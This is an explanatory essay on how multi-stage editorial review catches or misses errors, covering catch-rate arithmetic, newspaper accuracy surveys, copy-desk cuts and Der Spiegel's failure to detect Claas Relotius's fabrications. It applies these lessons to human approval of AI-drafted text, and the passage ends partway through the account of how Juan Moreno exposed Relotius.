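# What layered editorial review catches, and what that shows about human approval of AI-drafted text

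## Review stages, catch rates and shared misses

In editorial review, people other than the writer read and correct a text before its release. Newspapers, magazines, scientific journals and hospitals have long practised it, often with several readers in turn, on the theory that one person will notice what another overlooked. *The State of Fact-Checking in Science Journalism* (Borel, Sheikh and colleagues, 2018) quotes the science journalist George Johnson, who compared the older newsroom system to a series of nets, where an error that slips through one may be caught by the second, third or fourth. Johnson thought the system had since shrunk to one or two nets.

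AI language models now write some drafts that a person approves before release. As with older forms of review, how well this approval protects readers depends on how many errors each reviewer removes and how often reviewers miss the same ones. Here, a review stage is one pass over a text by a person or program that can change the text or stop its release.

### The path of a text

In a fully staffed organisation, a text goes from its writer to an assigning editor, a fact-checker, a copy editor, a proofreader and a final approver. Few organisations employ all six. *Professional Editorial Standards*, a guide from the association Editors Canada, says the stages can overlap or proceed differently.

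The writer gathers the material and keeps the notes, recordings and documents behind it. According to the University of Kansas' *What is Copy Editing?*, assigning editors decide what to cover, when, and who should do it. At newspapers, editors also challenge doubtful claims and check for gaps in sourcing or logic, though Borel and colleagues note that they look for likely problems and do not verify every line.

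Fact-checkers verify a text line by line. In what Borel and colleagues call the magazine model, someone who took no part in the reporting or editing compares each claim with the writer's source material, and sometimes interviews people in the story again. This checker has source access, meaning access to the recording, document or witness needed to check the text. Newspapers mostly work without fact-checkers and leave accuracy to the reporter. Among the science outlets in the survey, 34% gave the work to designated fact-checkers and 15% to copy editors; the rest relied on some combination of journalists and editors.

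Copy editors correct grammar, spelling and house style. Their duties on the Kansas list also include checking names, dates and arithmetic, watching for libel, and writing headlines. Some check facts against written sources, but they seldom call anyone back. A copy editor can therefore see that three percentages add up to 104, but has little chance of catching a plausible quotation that a mayor never said. The proofreader then checks the laid-out page for spelling slips, wrong captions and broken cross-references. Editors Canada's *Definitions of editorial skills* adds that proofreading is "not a substitute for editing".

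Final approval doesn't always mean that an editor has read the whole text. The Slot's *What Exactly Is a Copy Editor?*, an account of the print-era newspaper copy desk, describes the editor who released stories for typesetting, known as the slot and usually the head of the desk. Depending on the paper, the hour and how busy the desk was, the slot might reread the whole story or look only at the headline and perhaps the opening. Proofreading usually came after the edition had closed.

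### Catch rates and the escape formula

A review stage's catch rate is the share of the errors reaching it that it removes. If a draft contains 50 errors and an editor removes 30, the editor's catch rate is 60%. If a copy editor then removes another 10, the copy editor's catch rate is 50%, because only 20 errors were left to find. The 10 errors still in the text after the last review stage are called escaped errors.

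If the stages miss errors independently, the share that escapes is the product of their miss rates:

share escaping = (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × … × (1 − cₙ)

Here c₁ is the catch rate of stage 1, c₂ is the catch rate of stage 2, and so on. Independence means that an error one reader has missed is no harder for the next reader to catch than any other error. Three independent stages that each catch 60% of errors let through 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, or 6.4%. A fourth would reduce this to about 2.6%. On these assumptions, a system with enough stages can catch nearly all errors even if each reader is mediocre.

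The formula also assumes that a stage only removes errors, but a stage can also add them. In *As copy desks vanish, ‘the stakes are higher’ for newsrooms*, Vento describes how Elise De Los Santos, a former *Chicago Tribune* copy editor, reworked a headline about the Cubs' opening day to fit a single column. One person looked at it afterwards, but the headline was wrong when it ran and the paper had to correct it.

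### When readers overlook the same errors

The more serious weakness is the assumption that reviewers miss errors independently. Some errors are harder to see than others, and an error that one competent reader has missed is more likely than average to be a hard one. A shared miss is an error that several reviewers overlook for the same reason. For example, reviewers who don't have the recording will miss a misheard name that is spelled plausibly and consistently, however many of them read the text.

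In an extreme case, no reader can see 20% of the errors, and each stage catches 75% of the rest. One stage still catches 60% of all errors (0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6), so testing a single reader would not distinguish this case from the earlier one. The cases differ in how many errors later readers catch. The table starts both cases with 10,000 errors.

| After stage | Independent misses: errors left | Catch rate of that stage | Shared misses: errors left | Catch rate of that stage |
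|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 60% | 4,000 | 60% |
| 2 | 1,600 | 60% | 2,500 | 37.5% |
| 3 | 640 | 60% | 2,125 | 15% |

With shared misses, three stages let 21% of errors through, more than three times the 6.4% of the independent case. Adding more stages can't bring the figure below 20%. The third reader's catch rate is only 15%, although that reader is exactly as careful and skilled as the first. A low catch rate at a late stage is weak evidence that the reader was lazy, because the earlier stages may already have caught everything that this kind of reading can find.

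The result holds even though real errors do not divide neatly into visible and invisible ones. In *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, Tierney (1983) objected to a model that gave every misprint the same chance of detection, because "adn" and "hte" are far easier to spot than two slips inside a long German journal title or a wrong cross-reference to an equation. If the chance of detection p varies from error to error, the expected share left after k readings is the average of (1 − p)ᵏ. That is always larger than the figure from putting the average p into the formula, unless p does not vary at all. In one of Tierney's examples, where readers catch 90% of errors on average, the simple formula predicts that one error in 10,000 will survive four readings. The true figure in that example is 22 times as high. Tierney chose the spread of difficulty for illustration and did not measure it, so the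 example shows how wrong the formula can be but does not show how wrong it is for actual proofreaders.

Software engineers ran into the same problem, and their work suggests combining different kinds of check as a partial remedy. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, proved that repeating one kind of check always leaves at least as many faults as independence predicts, and more whenever some faults are harder to find than others. With two different kinds of check, the chance that both miss a fault is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of those rates across faults. The covariance is positive when the same faults are hard for both checks and negative when the faults one check tends to miss are easy for the other, in which case the pair misses fewer faults than independence predicts.

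Littlewood and colleagues illustrated this with an experiment on two simulated railway-signalling programs, each containing eight planted faults. Twenty-seven students searched for faults by reading the code and thirty-six by testing the programs. The average code reader missed 42.6% of the faults and the average tester 48.3%. Nobody worked in pairs, but the researchers used the miss rates for each fault to calculate how pairs would perform. Two code readers would both miss 24.4% of the faults, compared with about 18% if their misses were independent. A code reader and a tester would both miss 18.9%, so a tester would be a better partner for a code reader than a second code reader, even though testers did worse alone. These calculated results favour a chain of reviewers with different tasks and different evidence over one in which everyone repeats the same reading.

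In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), sixty students searched a spreadsheet for eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals caught 63% of the errors and groups caught 83%. If the three members had missed errors independently, their combined findings would have covered about 95%. The group meetings found no errors that all three members had missed on their own, and one group left out an error that a member had already found.

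Keeping people apart does not make their mistakes independent either. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification, told them not to discuss the work, and ran each program on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply about 126 such cases. Four of the programmers had wrongly assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is always equivalent to comparing the angles. The students were writing programs, not reviewing them, so the result applies to editing only by analogy. But it shows that people can make mistakes in the same places without discussing their work, because those parts of the problem are hard.

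### Four ways of measuring review

To measure a catch rate, a researcher must know how many errors reached the reader, and the simplest way to know is to plant them. Panko and the railway researchers both did this. The method yields a catch rate for each reader and each type of error. However, planted errors may be easier or harder to see than natural ones, and an experimenter is unlikely to plant a kind of mistake that nobody has thought of. The railway researchers reduced this problem by using faults they had found at real signalling contractors. Readers who know they are being tested may also read more carefully than they normally would at work.

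Researchers can avoid using artificial errors by comparing the text with a true record, such as a recording of the original speech. They can make this comparison after every stage and count the errors each stage removed, left alone or introduced. This is possible for dictated medical notes but not for most news stories, since no single record contains everything the story ought to get right. The method also only detects differences from the record. If a doctor dictates the wrong dose and the typist copies it faithfully, the comparison won't reveal the mistake.

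A published-error audit counts the errors left in released text. One common form is the accuracy survey, in which people named in news stories report the mistakes they see. Audits measure the errors that reach readers, and over several years they can show whether published accuracy is getting better or worse. Audits alone, though, cannot give a catch rate. Suppose two newspapers each publish five errors a day, but editors at one stopped five of the ten errors in reporters' drafts, while editors at the other stopped 95 of 100. An audit would rate the two newspapers equal because it doesn't count the errors that editors stopped. For the same reason, a high rate of published errors does not prove that review is useless, since the drafts may have been far worse.

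Counting published corrections takes less work than an audit, but the counts are harder to interpret. A correction appears only after someone notices the error, reports it and persuades the publisher to admit it. A newspaper with many corrections may make many mistakes, or it may be unusually willing to admit them. Corrections are useful mainly as examples of errors that got through every stage. Their number is an even weaker guide than an audit to how many errors there were to begin with.

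In the 1970s, the mathematician George Pólya proposed another method, which estimates the number of errors in a text when the true number is unknown. Two proofreaders read the same text separately. If one finds *a* errors, the other finds *b*, and *c* of these are the same, the total is roughly *ab/c*, because *c/b*, the share of the second reader's finds that the first reader also made, estimates the first reader's catch rate. Weisstein, in *Proofreading Mistakes*, gives the matching estimate for the errors both readers missed, (*a* − *c*)(*b* − *c*)/*c*. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, proved that for independent readers with fixed catch rates, the estimated total is almost always within a small percentage of the true number when the text contains many errors.

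Shared misses also make this method underestimate the number of errors, and an editor can't detect the problem from the readers' counts. Suppose a text has 100 errors, 20 of them invisible to both readers, and each reader catches 75% of the other 80. Each finds 60, and on average they have 45 in common. Pólya's formula estimates the total as 60 × 60 / 45 = 80. Together the readers have found 75 different errors, so the formula implies that they missed 5, when they actually missed 25. The estimate omits all 20 invisible errors, and the close agreement between the readers makes the text look cleaner than it is.

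### Machine drafts as an object of review

When a machine writes the draft, editors may miss errors for two further reasons. Automation complacency is checking a machine's work less closely because it is usually right, such as skimming today's AI summary because the last fifty were fine. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, such as taking a date from the summary without opening the court judgment behind it. Psychologists have studied both in the laboratory, mostly with tasks other than editing.

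A fluent machine draft may also be harder to review than a human one, even for an attentive reader. A tired or careless writer tends to leave traces, such as a clumsy paragraph or a misspelled name, which prompt an experienced editor to check the facts nearby. A language model can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one, so the editor doesn't get that hint. A reporter can also produce a notebook or explain where a figure came from. A machine draft may contain a fabrication (usually called a hallucination when an AI model produces it), meaning a quotation, source or fact that corresponds to nothing real, and there are no notes to check it against. The reviewer then has to establish that something does not exist, which usually takes longer than confirming that it does.

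This is reasoning about likely causes, and the size of the effect would have to be measured. Polished prose would probably do the most damage by increasing the share of errors that no reader can detect from the text alone. If that share rose from 20% to 40%, and each of three readers still caught 75% of the other errors, the share escaping all three would rise from 21% to 41%. A fourth reader without sources would barely reduce that figure, but one who had the recording or the documents might, because they could detect some of those errors.

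## Newspapers: gatekeeping, desk editing and the errors that reach print

Newspaper editors choose stories and correct them, and researchers have mostly studied the two jobs separately. Gatekeeping research examines how editors choose stories. Another line of research, which began in 1936, counts the errors in printed stories. Neither measures the share of errors that editors catch, but the counts show which kinds get past them.

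### Gatekeeping: which stories get in

The founding study of gatekeeping, David Manning White's *The "Gatekeeper"* (1950, reprinted 1964), followed a single editor. White took the term from the social scientist Kurt Lewin, who had described news as passing through gates where someone lets it in or keeps it out. The editor, whom White called Mr. Gates, worked for a morning newspaper in the American Midwest with a circulation of about 30,000. As its wire editor, he chose national and international stories from the copy sent by three news agencies. For one week in February 1949 he kept the dispatches he rejected, and after finishing his pages at one in the morning he noted why he had rejected them.

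Mr. Gates received about 12,000 column inches of copy and printed 1,297, roughly a tenth. White's tally of his reasons for rejecting stories has 1,333 entries. In 640, the paper had no space left or the story had come too late, and in 172 he was waiting for a later version. He called 104 stories uninteresting and another 80 dull, vague or slow. He marked 16 as propaganda, and on one he wrote "He's too Red". None of the listed reasons was factual error. Mr. Gates may still have corrected many mistakes in the stories he printed, since he also copy-edited them and wrote their headlines, but White asked him to explain only the rejections.

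Gieber (1956), in *Across the Desk*, interviewed and observed the wire editors of 16 Wisconsin afternoon dailies that took their wire news only from the Associated Press. All the editors relied on the agency to some degree for accuracy. Eleven did little copy-editing, and several left mistakes in the original copy to the proofreaders. Almost all blamed a lack of time, and most admitted that they were likely to make mistakes when they scanned copy so fast. Eleven received the agency's copy on punched tape for automatic typesetting, and ten of those said the tape made their work easier because they no longer had to check the style. Their habits resemble automation complacency, except that they were trusting an agency staffed by people. Gieber didn't count the errors the editors missed.

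Later gatekeeping studies compared the mix of topics on the wire with the mix in print. Gold and Simmons, cited in Whitney (1982), examined 24 Iowa dailies that depended on one Associated Press circuit. They ranked topics by their share of the wire copy and by their share of the printed news, and the two rankings agreed with a coefficient of 0.915, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The editors therefore passed on the agency's balance of news almost unchanged. This comparison doesn't measure how many errors they corrected in the copy.

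One German study followed errors from the wire into print. *Getting the Facts Straight in a Digital Era* (Porlezza and Russ-Mohl, 2012) reports that Barbara Baerns found in 1999 that about 90% of news-agency reports were correct, but that newspapers did not correct the others and multiplied the errors by printing them. If that is typical, newspaper desks catch almost no errors in agency copy. A likely reason is that editors in another city can't check the copy against its sources, since they have neither the agency reporter's notes nor the witness's phone number.

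### Accuracy surveys: what gets past the desk

In 1936 Mitchell Charnley of the University of Minnesota clipped 1,000 stories from three Minneapolis dailies and posted them to people named in them, asking what was wrong. He got 591 back, and 46% contained at least one error. Later researchers used much the same method elsewhere. Brown surveyed weeklies in Oklahoma, Berry three newspapers in California, Blankenburg two West Coast dailies, Marshall the press in Tucson and Tillinghast two dailies in San Jose. The largest of these surveys is *Accuracy Matters*, a 2005 paper by Scott Maier of the University of Oregon. Jonathan Stray reproduces Maier's table of the results on his blog:

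| Researcher | Year | Stories with an error | Errors per story | Stories returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charnley | 1936 | 46% | 0.77 | 591 |
| Brown | 1965 | 41% | 0.86 | 143 |
| Berry | 1967 | 54% | 1.52 | 270 |
| Blankenburg | 1968 | 60% | 1.17 | 332 |
| Marshall | 1974 | 52% | 1.12 | 267 |
| Tillinghast | 1980 | 47% | 0.91 | 270 |
| Maier | 1999 | 55% | 1.13 | 286 |
| Maier and Meyer | 2005 | 61% | 1.36 | 3,287 |

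Porlezza and Russ-Mohl conclude from this research that error rates have been rising, while Stray thinks they have held about steady. The table supports Stray better. Blankenburg found an error rate of 60% in 1968, and the surveys covered different newspapers in different places. Some surveys were also small. Brown's covered 143 stories, so chance alone could have moved its 41% rate by about eight percentage points in either direction.

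For the 2005 paper, Maier sent out 4,800 stories from 14 newspapers and got replies for 68% of them. The 14 were part of a larger audit of 22 newspapers that Maier carried out with Philip Meyer. Newswatch's *New revelation* (2007) describes the procedure. Researchers clipped every locally produced story with a byline from the front, metro, business and lifestyle sections until they had enough, usually 400 per newspaper. They excluded sports, columns, reviews and editorials. They mailed the questionnaires only after collecting all the stories, so that reporters would not find out and take extra care.

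Maier's often-quoted 61% combines two kinds of complaint. Berry introduced the distinction in 1967 between factual errors, such as a wrong name or date, and subjective errors, where the facts may be right but the story misleads by omission or emphasis. Maier's sources found at least one factual error in 48% of the stories and at least one subjective error in 46.5%. Since 61% had an error of either kind, about a third of all stories had both, and about 13% had only subjective ones. The 48% figure is more useful for judging whether editors catch mistakes, because an editor and a source can usually agree on a person's job title but may never agree on whether a story was sensational.

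*News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) breaks the American results down by type. Sources reported a misquotation in 21% of the stories, a wrong headline in 15%, a wrong number in 13% and a misspelling in 10%. Misquotations, which a copy editor can rarely detect from the text alone, were the most common factual error. That fits the idea that layers of review miss the same errors, though reporters may also just make more misquotations than other errors.

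At newspapers with a copy desk, the desk usually writes the headlines, so some headline errors probably began during review. Another editor could often have caught them just by comparing the headline with the story.

### Switzerland and Italy

Porlezza and colleagues repeated the survey in 2008 with five regional dailies in Switzerland and five in Italy, taking 200 stories from each. Sources found factual errors in 60% of the Swiss stories and 52% of the Italian ones. Swiss sources rated the errors slightly less serious than American sources had, with an average of 2.5 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.8.

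The researchers suggest editing as one explanation for the higher Swiss figure. European reporters tend to review each other's work, whereas at least two full-time editors traditionally read an American story before publication. If that were the cause, it would be evidence that dedicated editors reduce the number of errors that reach print. However, the researchers also suggest that Swiss sources may judge stories more strictly, and they warn against concluding that Swiss or Italian newspapers are less accurate than American ones.

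The response rates are another reason for caution. Only 50% of the Swiss sources and 15% of the Italian ones replied, and people who had spotted a mistake may have been more likely to reply. The factual error rate for all 1,000 Swiss stories would be 30% if none of the sources who didn't reply would have reported an error, and 80% if all of them would have. The same calculation gives 33% to 65% for the American survey and 8% to 93% for the Italian one. The true rates are unlikely to be near these extremes, but the ranges overlap so much that the ranking of the three countries could easily be wrong. Porlezza and colleagues call the Italian results exploratory.

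### Are sources fair judges?

People named in a news story may find fault with it even when it is accurate, because they regret a quotation or resent the space given to an opponent. Tillinghast (1982), in *Newspaper Errors*, tested this by showing sources' complaints to the reporters who had written the stories. The sources had found errors in 47% of 270 stories from the *San Jose Mercury* and the *San Jose News*. The reporters disputed 78% of the 200 complaints about their copy. They accepted 46% of the complaints about factual errors but only 5% of those about subjective errors.

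This is strong evidence against treating the subjective complaints as errors, but weaker evidence against the factual ones, because reporters aren't neutral either. Reporters over 35 accepted 40% of all complaints, while those aged 35 or under accepted only 14%. The older reporters may have received better-founded complaints, but they may also have found it easier to admit a mistake. If we take the reporters' word on every complaint, there were about 44 agreed errors in the 270 stories, so at most 16% of the stories contained one. Tillinghast's own estimate is slightly higher, at two stories in ten.

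If reporters everywhere would accept 46% of factual complaints, Maier's 48% would fall to about 22%. It might fall further, since Maier counted misquotations as factual errors and Tillinghast did not. That would still be a high error rate for stories that editors had already read.

Sources can also report too few errors. Blankenburg found that sources were gentler with reporters they knew personally. A source can also check only part of a story well. A mayor will notice being misquoted, but probably not a wrong age for someone else in the article.

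Independent checking avoids both problems. In a 2009 Irish study that Porlezza and colleagues summarise, researchers checked 54 newspaper items themselves and found at least one error in 29 of them, or 54%. With so few items, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. Even so, the result makes it hard to dismiss the American surveys as mere complaints from people in the news. Kocher and Shaw had earlier suggested checking stories against official records, but those records can also be wrong.

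### Why corrections are a poor measure of editing

Maier then looked at how many of the reported errors the newspapers had corrected. This study covered 10 newspapers, eight of which were also among the 14 in the 2005 paper, and counted only factual errors. As Jack Shafer reported in *Slate* in 2007, the researchers sent 3,600 stories to sources, about 69% of whom replied. Those respondents identified 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories. The newspapers had published corrections for 23 of those stories, or 1.9%, and no newspaper had corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories.

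Most errors never reached the corrections desk, because only about one source in ten told the newspaper. Maier wrote in *Nieman Reports* in 2009 that 130 sources had informed the newspaper of an error, but only four corrections followed. Some of the other 126 complaints may have been mistaken or too trivial to print. Even if only 46% of the 1,220 stories were wrong, in line with what Tillinghast's reporters accepted, the newspapers would have corrected only about 4% of them.

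The number of corrections therefore depends heavily on how a newspaper handles complaints. *The New York Times* published about one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. Shafer thinks the number rose because the paper had begun to invite complaints by email and a toll-free telephone line, not because it was getting sloppier. National Public Radio adopted a stricter corrections policy in 2008 and, according to Maier, then posted nearly as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years.

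Suppose a newspaper publishes 1,000 flawed stories a year and corrects 2% of them, or 20. It then hires better editors, who cut the flawed stories to 800, and adds a complaints form, which raises the correction rate to 4%. It now publishes 32 corrections a year, so anyone judging the editors by corrections would wrongly conclude that they had made the paper worse.

Published corrections also rarely show which review stage failed. Michael Bugeja and Jane Peterson of Iowa State University examined 600 corrections from 70 newspapers. According to *The Wilson Quarterly*'s *Forget the Error* (2007), they found that only 30% specified when the error happened and very few explained how.

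Corrections are more useful for studying the kinds of error that escape. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) classified 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* published from 2020 to 2023. Only four concerned grammar, while 121 concerned a wrong word, most often a name, and 79 a wrong number, date or unit. In 23 cases the writer had typed a word by its sound and chosen the wrong characters, as when a manager's name, Honda, was printed in different characters that are also read "Honda". Such sentences read normally, so a copy editor has no reason to question them.

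The small number of grammatical errors might mean that *Nikkei*'s editors remove them efficiently, or that the newspaper seldom prints a correction for grammar. The researchers also planted similar errors in *Nikkei* articles and asked language models to find them. GPT-5.4 scored 52% on F1, a measure that combines the share of wrong words a model finds with the share of its flags that are right. The researchers gave the models no outside sources, so the models worked under conditions similar to a copy editor's.

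Iwamoto and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected errors in human writing since language models drew their attention to machine-made ones. Some recent work does include both. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2026), for example, found hallucinated claims 8.2 times as likely in AI-generated articles as in human-written news. But that comparison covers only one kind of error, so it can't replace a new survey of all the errors in human-written stories.

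### The decline of the copy desk

Many newspapers have removed or weakened a review stage. Vento reports that *The New York Times* eliminated its copy desk in 2017 and *The Texas Tribune* laid off its entire desk in August 2023, though the *Los Angeles Times* kept a traditional one. Online stories had often bypassed the desk before then. Maier describes a survey of 155 American newspapers in which John Russial found that only half always copy-edited stories before posting them online and a quarter of the larger newspapers never did.

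Merrill Perlman, a former director of copy at *The New York Times*, told Vento that everyone who now handles a story has "a vested interest" in it, whereas the copy editor was a disinterested reader. How many more errors reach print as a result depends on which errors the desk used to catch and whether anyone else catches them now. Misspelled names, bad arithmetic and headlines that contradict the story would probably increase most. Misquotations might hardly change, because the desk could rarely detect them.

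Justin Martin and Ralph Martins came closest to testing this at real newspapers. They compared the corrections that five newspapers printed in the year before and the year after moving copy editing out of the newsroom, according to the American Press Institute's summary of their 2016 paper. The *Toronto Star* hired an outside company, while the *Hartford Courant*, the *Raleigh News & Observer*, the *Winston-Salem Journal* and the Newport News *Daily Press* moved the work to their parent companies. Corrections rose in Raleigh, fell in Newport News and did not differ at the other three. Across all five newspapers, corrections of numerical errors fell from 312 to 259, while corrections of times and dates rose from 151 to 178.

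None of the newspapers seems to have changed its corrections policy during the study, so a policy change probably doesn't explain the results. But if newspapers correct only about 2% of their flawed stories, a moderate change in the real number of errors could easily go unnoticed. Five newspapers are also too few to explain why Raleigh and Newport News went in opposite directions. Most importantly, these newspapers still had copy editors, who worked somewhere else. The result is modest evidence that copy editors don't need to work in the newsroom, but it doesn't show what happens when a newspaper has none.

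Fred Vultee of Wayne State University asked instead whether readers notice editing. He copy-edited eight published news articles for style, wording, grammar, clarity and organisation. In 2011 he showed 119 students four articles in his version and four as originally published. According to the American Press Institute, the students rated the edited articles as more professional, better organised, better written and more worth paying for. The average score for professionalism rose from 10.2 to 12.8, and the score for value rose from 7.5 to 8.8, still below the midpoint of the 1-to-24 scale.

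Vultee told Poynter (2012) that some of his "unedited" articles might have been edited before publication, in which case he was comparing light editing with thorough editing. In a later experiment, *Here's What to Know About Clickbait* (2020), Vultee again found that editing had the strongest influence on how readers judged quality or credibility.

These experiments make a good commercial case for copy editors, but they measured readers' impressions, not accuracy. One statement the students rated was "There are a lot of mistakes in this story", which they could judge only by what looked wrong to them. Correcting an article's grammar would probably have improved its score even if a false figure remained.

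## Magazine fact-checking and the fabricated reports at Der Spiegel

Newspaper copy editors rarely catch misquotations because they have neither the recording nor access to the speaker, but magazine fact-checkers can ask for both. *Der Spiegel*, a German news magazine with dozens of checkers, still printed invented stories for years, even though this access should make fact-checking one of the strongest review stages in journalism. *Rolling Stone* fact-checked a 2014 article about a campus rape and had to withdraw its central account 16 days after publication.

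### How a magazine checks a story

The checker first marks every statement that could be wrong. New checkers at *The New Yorker* print the proofs and underline all the facts, which leaves almost every word underlined, according to a history of the department excerpted on the blog hsu.cy (2025). The magazine checks everything it publishes in print and online, including poems, fiction and captions (Columbia Journalism Review, 2020). Fergus McIntosh of *The New Yorker*, quoted in beSpacific's *What's a Fact Anyway*, says nearly 30 people work in the department.

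Next, the checker asks the writer for the evidence behind each marked statement. At *Der Spiegel*, writers are supposed to mark their sources on the manuscript and attach the documents in order, though they have not always done so. A recording is better evidence of what someone said than a page of notes, which shows only what the writer wrote down.

The checker then goes back to the sources. News Literacy Matters' *How do journalists fact check without using the internet* (2020) describes how the actor Daniel Radcliffe, who was playing a fact-checker on Broadway, helped check a restaurant review at *The New Yorker*. He underlined the checkable facts, telephoned a man named Justin Bazdarich, warned him that some questions would seem boring, and began by asking how he spelled his surname. Checkers value sources who argue with them, since a source who agrees to everything may not be listening.

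Finally, the checker takes the problems to the writer and editor. *'We Stand Corrected'*, a scholarly chapter on *The New Yorker*, describes checkers as mediators between the writer, the editor, the copy editor and the lawyers. A document can settle the spelling of a name, but someone has to judge whether one witness is enough for a serious accusation, and the editor usually makes the final decision.

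Reading for plausibility is much quicker than fact-checking, because the reader asks only whether a statement fits with what they already know. Suppose a profile mentions that a mayor keeps her grandfather's medals on her desk. An editor reading for plausibility has no reason to object, whereas a fact-checker would call the mayor's office. Plausibility reading can stop an absurd claim, but it gives almost no protection against a writer who invents believable ones.

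Many publications have no formal fact-checking. In 2017 Deborah Blum of the Knight Science Journalism Program asked 25 science editors at a workshop how many worked regularly with fact-checkers, and about six raised their hands, according to Columbia Journalism Review (2018). Blum then commissioned the survey by Borel and colleagues, in which about a third of science outlets had no formal fact-checking procedure, according to the World Federation of Science Journalists' summary.

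### Claas Relotius and his checker

*Der Spiegel* was at the other extreme, with about 80 people in its documentation department, about 50 of whom verified articles before publication. Even so, Claas Relotius fabricated material on a large scale while writing for the magazine, as a freelancer from 2014 and as a staff reporter from April 2017. He wrote or contributed to about 60 texts for the magazine and its website, and won about 40 journalism prizes over his career.

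By the time *Der Spiegel* exposed Relotius on 19 December 2018, he had admitted that at least 14 articles were partly invented, according to iMediaEthics' *Der Spiegel reporter faked interviews, quotes, sources in at least 14 articles*. The documentation department and editors later rechecked all his texts and found almost all of them incorrect or completely falsified, as Brigitte Fehrle wrote in *The Relotius Scandal*. His article about a small town in Minnesota opened with a sign reading "Mexicans keep out" that never existed, and he reportedly invented a telephone interview with the parents of the football player Colin Kaepernick, according to WRVO (2018).

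Fehrle was one of three journalists on the commission that investigated how this had happened. The other two worked for *Der Spiegel*, and Relotius declined to speak to them, so their account gives only the magazine's side, though it is highly critical of the magazine. *Der Fall Relotius* (2019), the commission's final report, explains that the size of the department gave a misleading impression of how closely anyone had checked his work. Specialists checked most articles, but Relotius's desk, the society desk, had kept its own checker since 2001. That one person, with a half-time assistant, verified long reports from anywhere in the world on any subject.

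The rules also required less checking for reportage, a narrative form that depends on what the reporter saw and heard. Checkers made only a limited effort to verify descriptions of places and people's surroundings. Relotius took advantage of this. When a detail was unverifiable or contradicted other evidence, he often claimed to have observed it himself or seen it in files on location. He pointed out minor problems to checkers and told them not to bother with other passages, saying he had the information from the local police.

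Lucas Graves of the Reuters Institute told the Associated Press that such checking may find spelling mistakes and inaccuracies but isn't designed to catch deliberate fabrication (Bangor Daily News, 2018). *Der Spiegel* initially gave a similar explanation, saying that Relotius's reporting on location had rested on the "fundamental trust" that editors place in journalists (quoted by ayjay in *Advice for Der Spiegel*). A checker who trusts the reporter about everything that happened on location can't check those passages against their sources, however large the department is. Invented references in scientific journals and AI-written quotations in newspapers also get through when reviewers assume that the source exists.

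But this explanation doesn't fully excuse the checkers. The recheck found glaring mistakes by the society desk's checker, even under the weaker rules for reportage. Colleagues had noticed that the manuscripts he checked came back with unusually few corrections. The heads of the documentation department concluded that very careful checking could have uncovered the fabrications if the checkers had already been sceptical of Relotius. A made-up scene may be impossible to disprove from an office in Hamburg, but its author will probably also get some checkable details wrong. A pattern of small errors would have been a reason to ask for more evidence.

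In November 2015, a reader checked a short Relotius article about a British woman who had used a First World War shell as a vase, and found several errors with a simple Google search. The woman later told *Der Spiegel* that the article repeated mistakes from other newspapers, including the claim that the shell was live when she called the police. Relotius had apparently copied them from the British press. A checker who compared his text with those newspapers would have missed these mistakes because the newspapers contained them too, but a call to the woman could have caught them.

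### Trust that passed from one stage to the next

The editors who handled Relotius's work mostly admired it. Ullrich Fichtner, a senior editor who had discovered him for the magazine, wrote in 2018 that an editor who receives such a story first enjoys its quality and judges its structure and imagery, not whether it is true. Klaus Brinkbäumer, then editor-in-chief, remembered two moments of doubt, one of them about an interview in which a woman of almost 100, living in the United States, commented on current German politics. The article's own mention of doubts and memory lapses reassured him. A skilled fabricator can anticipate readers' objections and answer them in the text, so plausibility is a particularly poor test of such stories.

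People at *Der Spiegel* also relied on checks by others. In April 2017 a crew from its television company went to Iraq and found a boy whom Relotius had written about. His name, prison and wishes for the future differed from those in the article, and the other boy in the story did not seem to be his brother. Relotius explained away the differences, and the film's author agreed to his request to change the boy's name to the one in the article. The crew did not investigate further, partly because they assumed the documentation department had verified the article.

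The commission heard that some editors generally saw error-free articles as the responsibility of the checkers and lawyers. One checker said that two or three writers would have no chance in the market without the checking department. Gieber's wire editors had similarly relied on the Associated Press. If a writer takes less care because a checker will read the text, and the checker takes less care because the writer is famous, two review stages may together catch fewer errors than one careful reader would.

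To counter this, the commission proposed two random draws each week. The checkers would examine the first story in much greater depth, asking for notes, photographs, recordings and the contact details of everyone involved, including translators and drivers. They would not check the second story at all, so that every writer had to work as if nobody would catch the mistakes. If an issue contained 50 stories, each equally likely to be drawn for the deeper check, a reporter who published 60 invented stories would have about a 70% chance of facing at least one such check (1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.70). The commission wanted to draw a page number, so the chance would be higher for long reports. Leaving a story unchecked is riskier, because errors that the checkers would have caught will reach readers.

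Letters from readers could have been another check. The reader who investigated the shell sent his findings to the editor-in-chief's address, and staff forwarded them to Brinkbäumer and Matthias Geyer, the head of the society desk, but nobody replied. Brinkbäumer recalled asking the desk to answer, and Geyer did not remember the email. Another reader sent Relotius an annotated copy of his article about American executions because she suspected he had made it up, and he persuaded her otherwise. Relotius also interfered with the English translation of several articles, which presumably made the Americans he described less likely to read them.

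### How Juan Moreno exposed the fabrications

Juan Moreno, a freelance reporter for *Der Spiegel*, became suspicious while working with Relotius on "Jaegers Grenze", a story about migrants heading for the United States and a militia on the border. Moreno reported from Mexico, while Relotius supposedly joined the militia. On 14 November 2018, Moreno found that the man Relotius called Chris Jaeger was named Chris Maloof in *The New York Times*. He emailed his evidence in confidence to the society desk's checker that evening, two days before the story appeared in the digital edition. The checker replied that he was responsible only for normal verification and otherwise had to believe the author.

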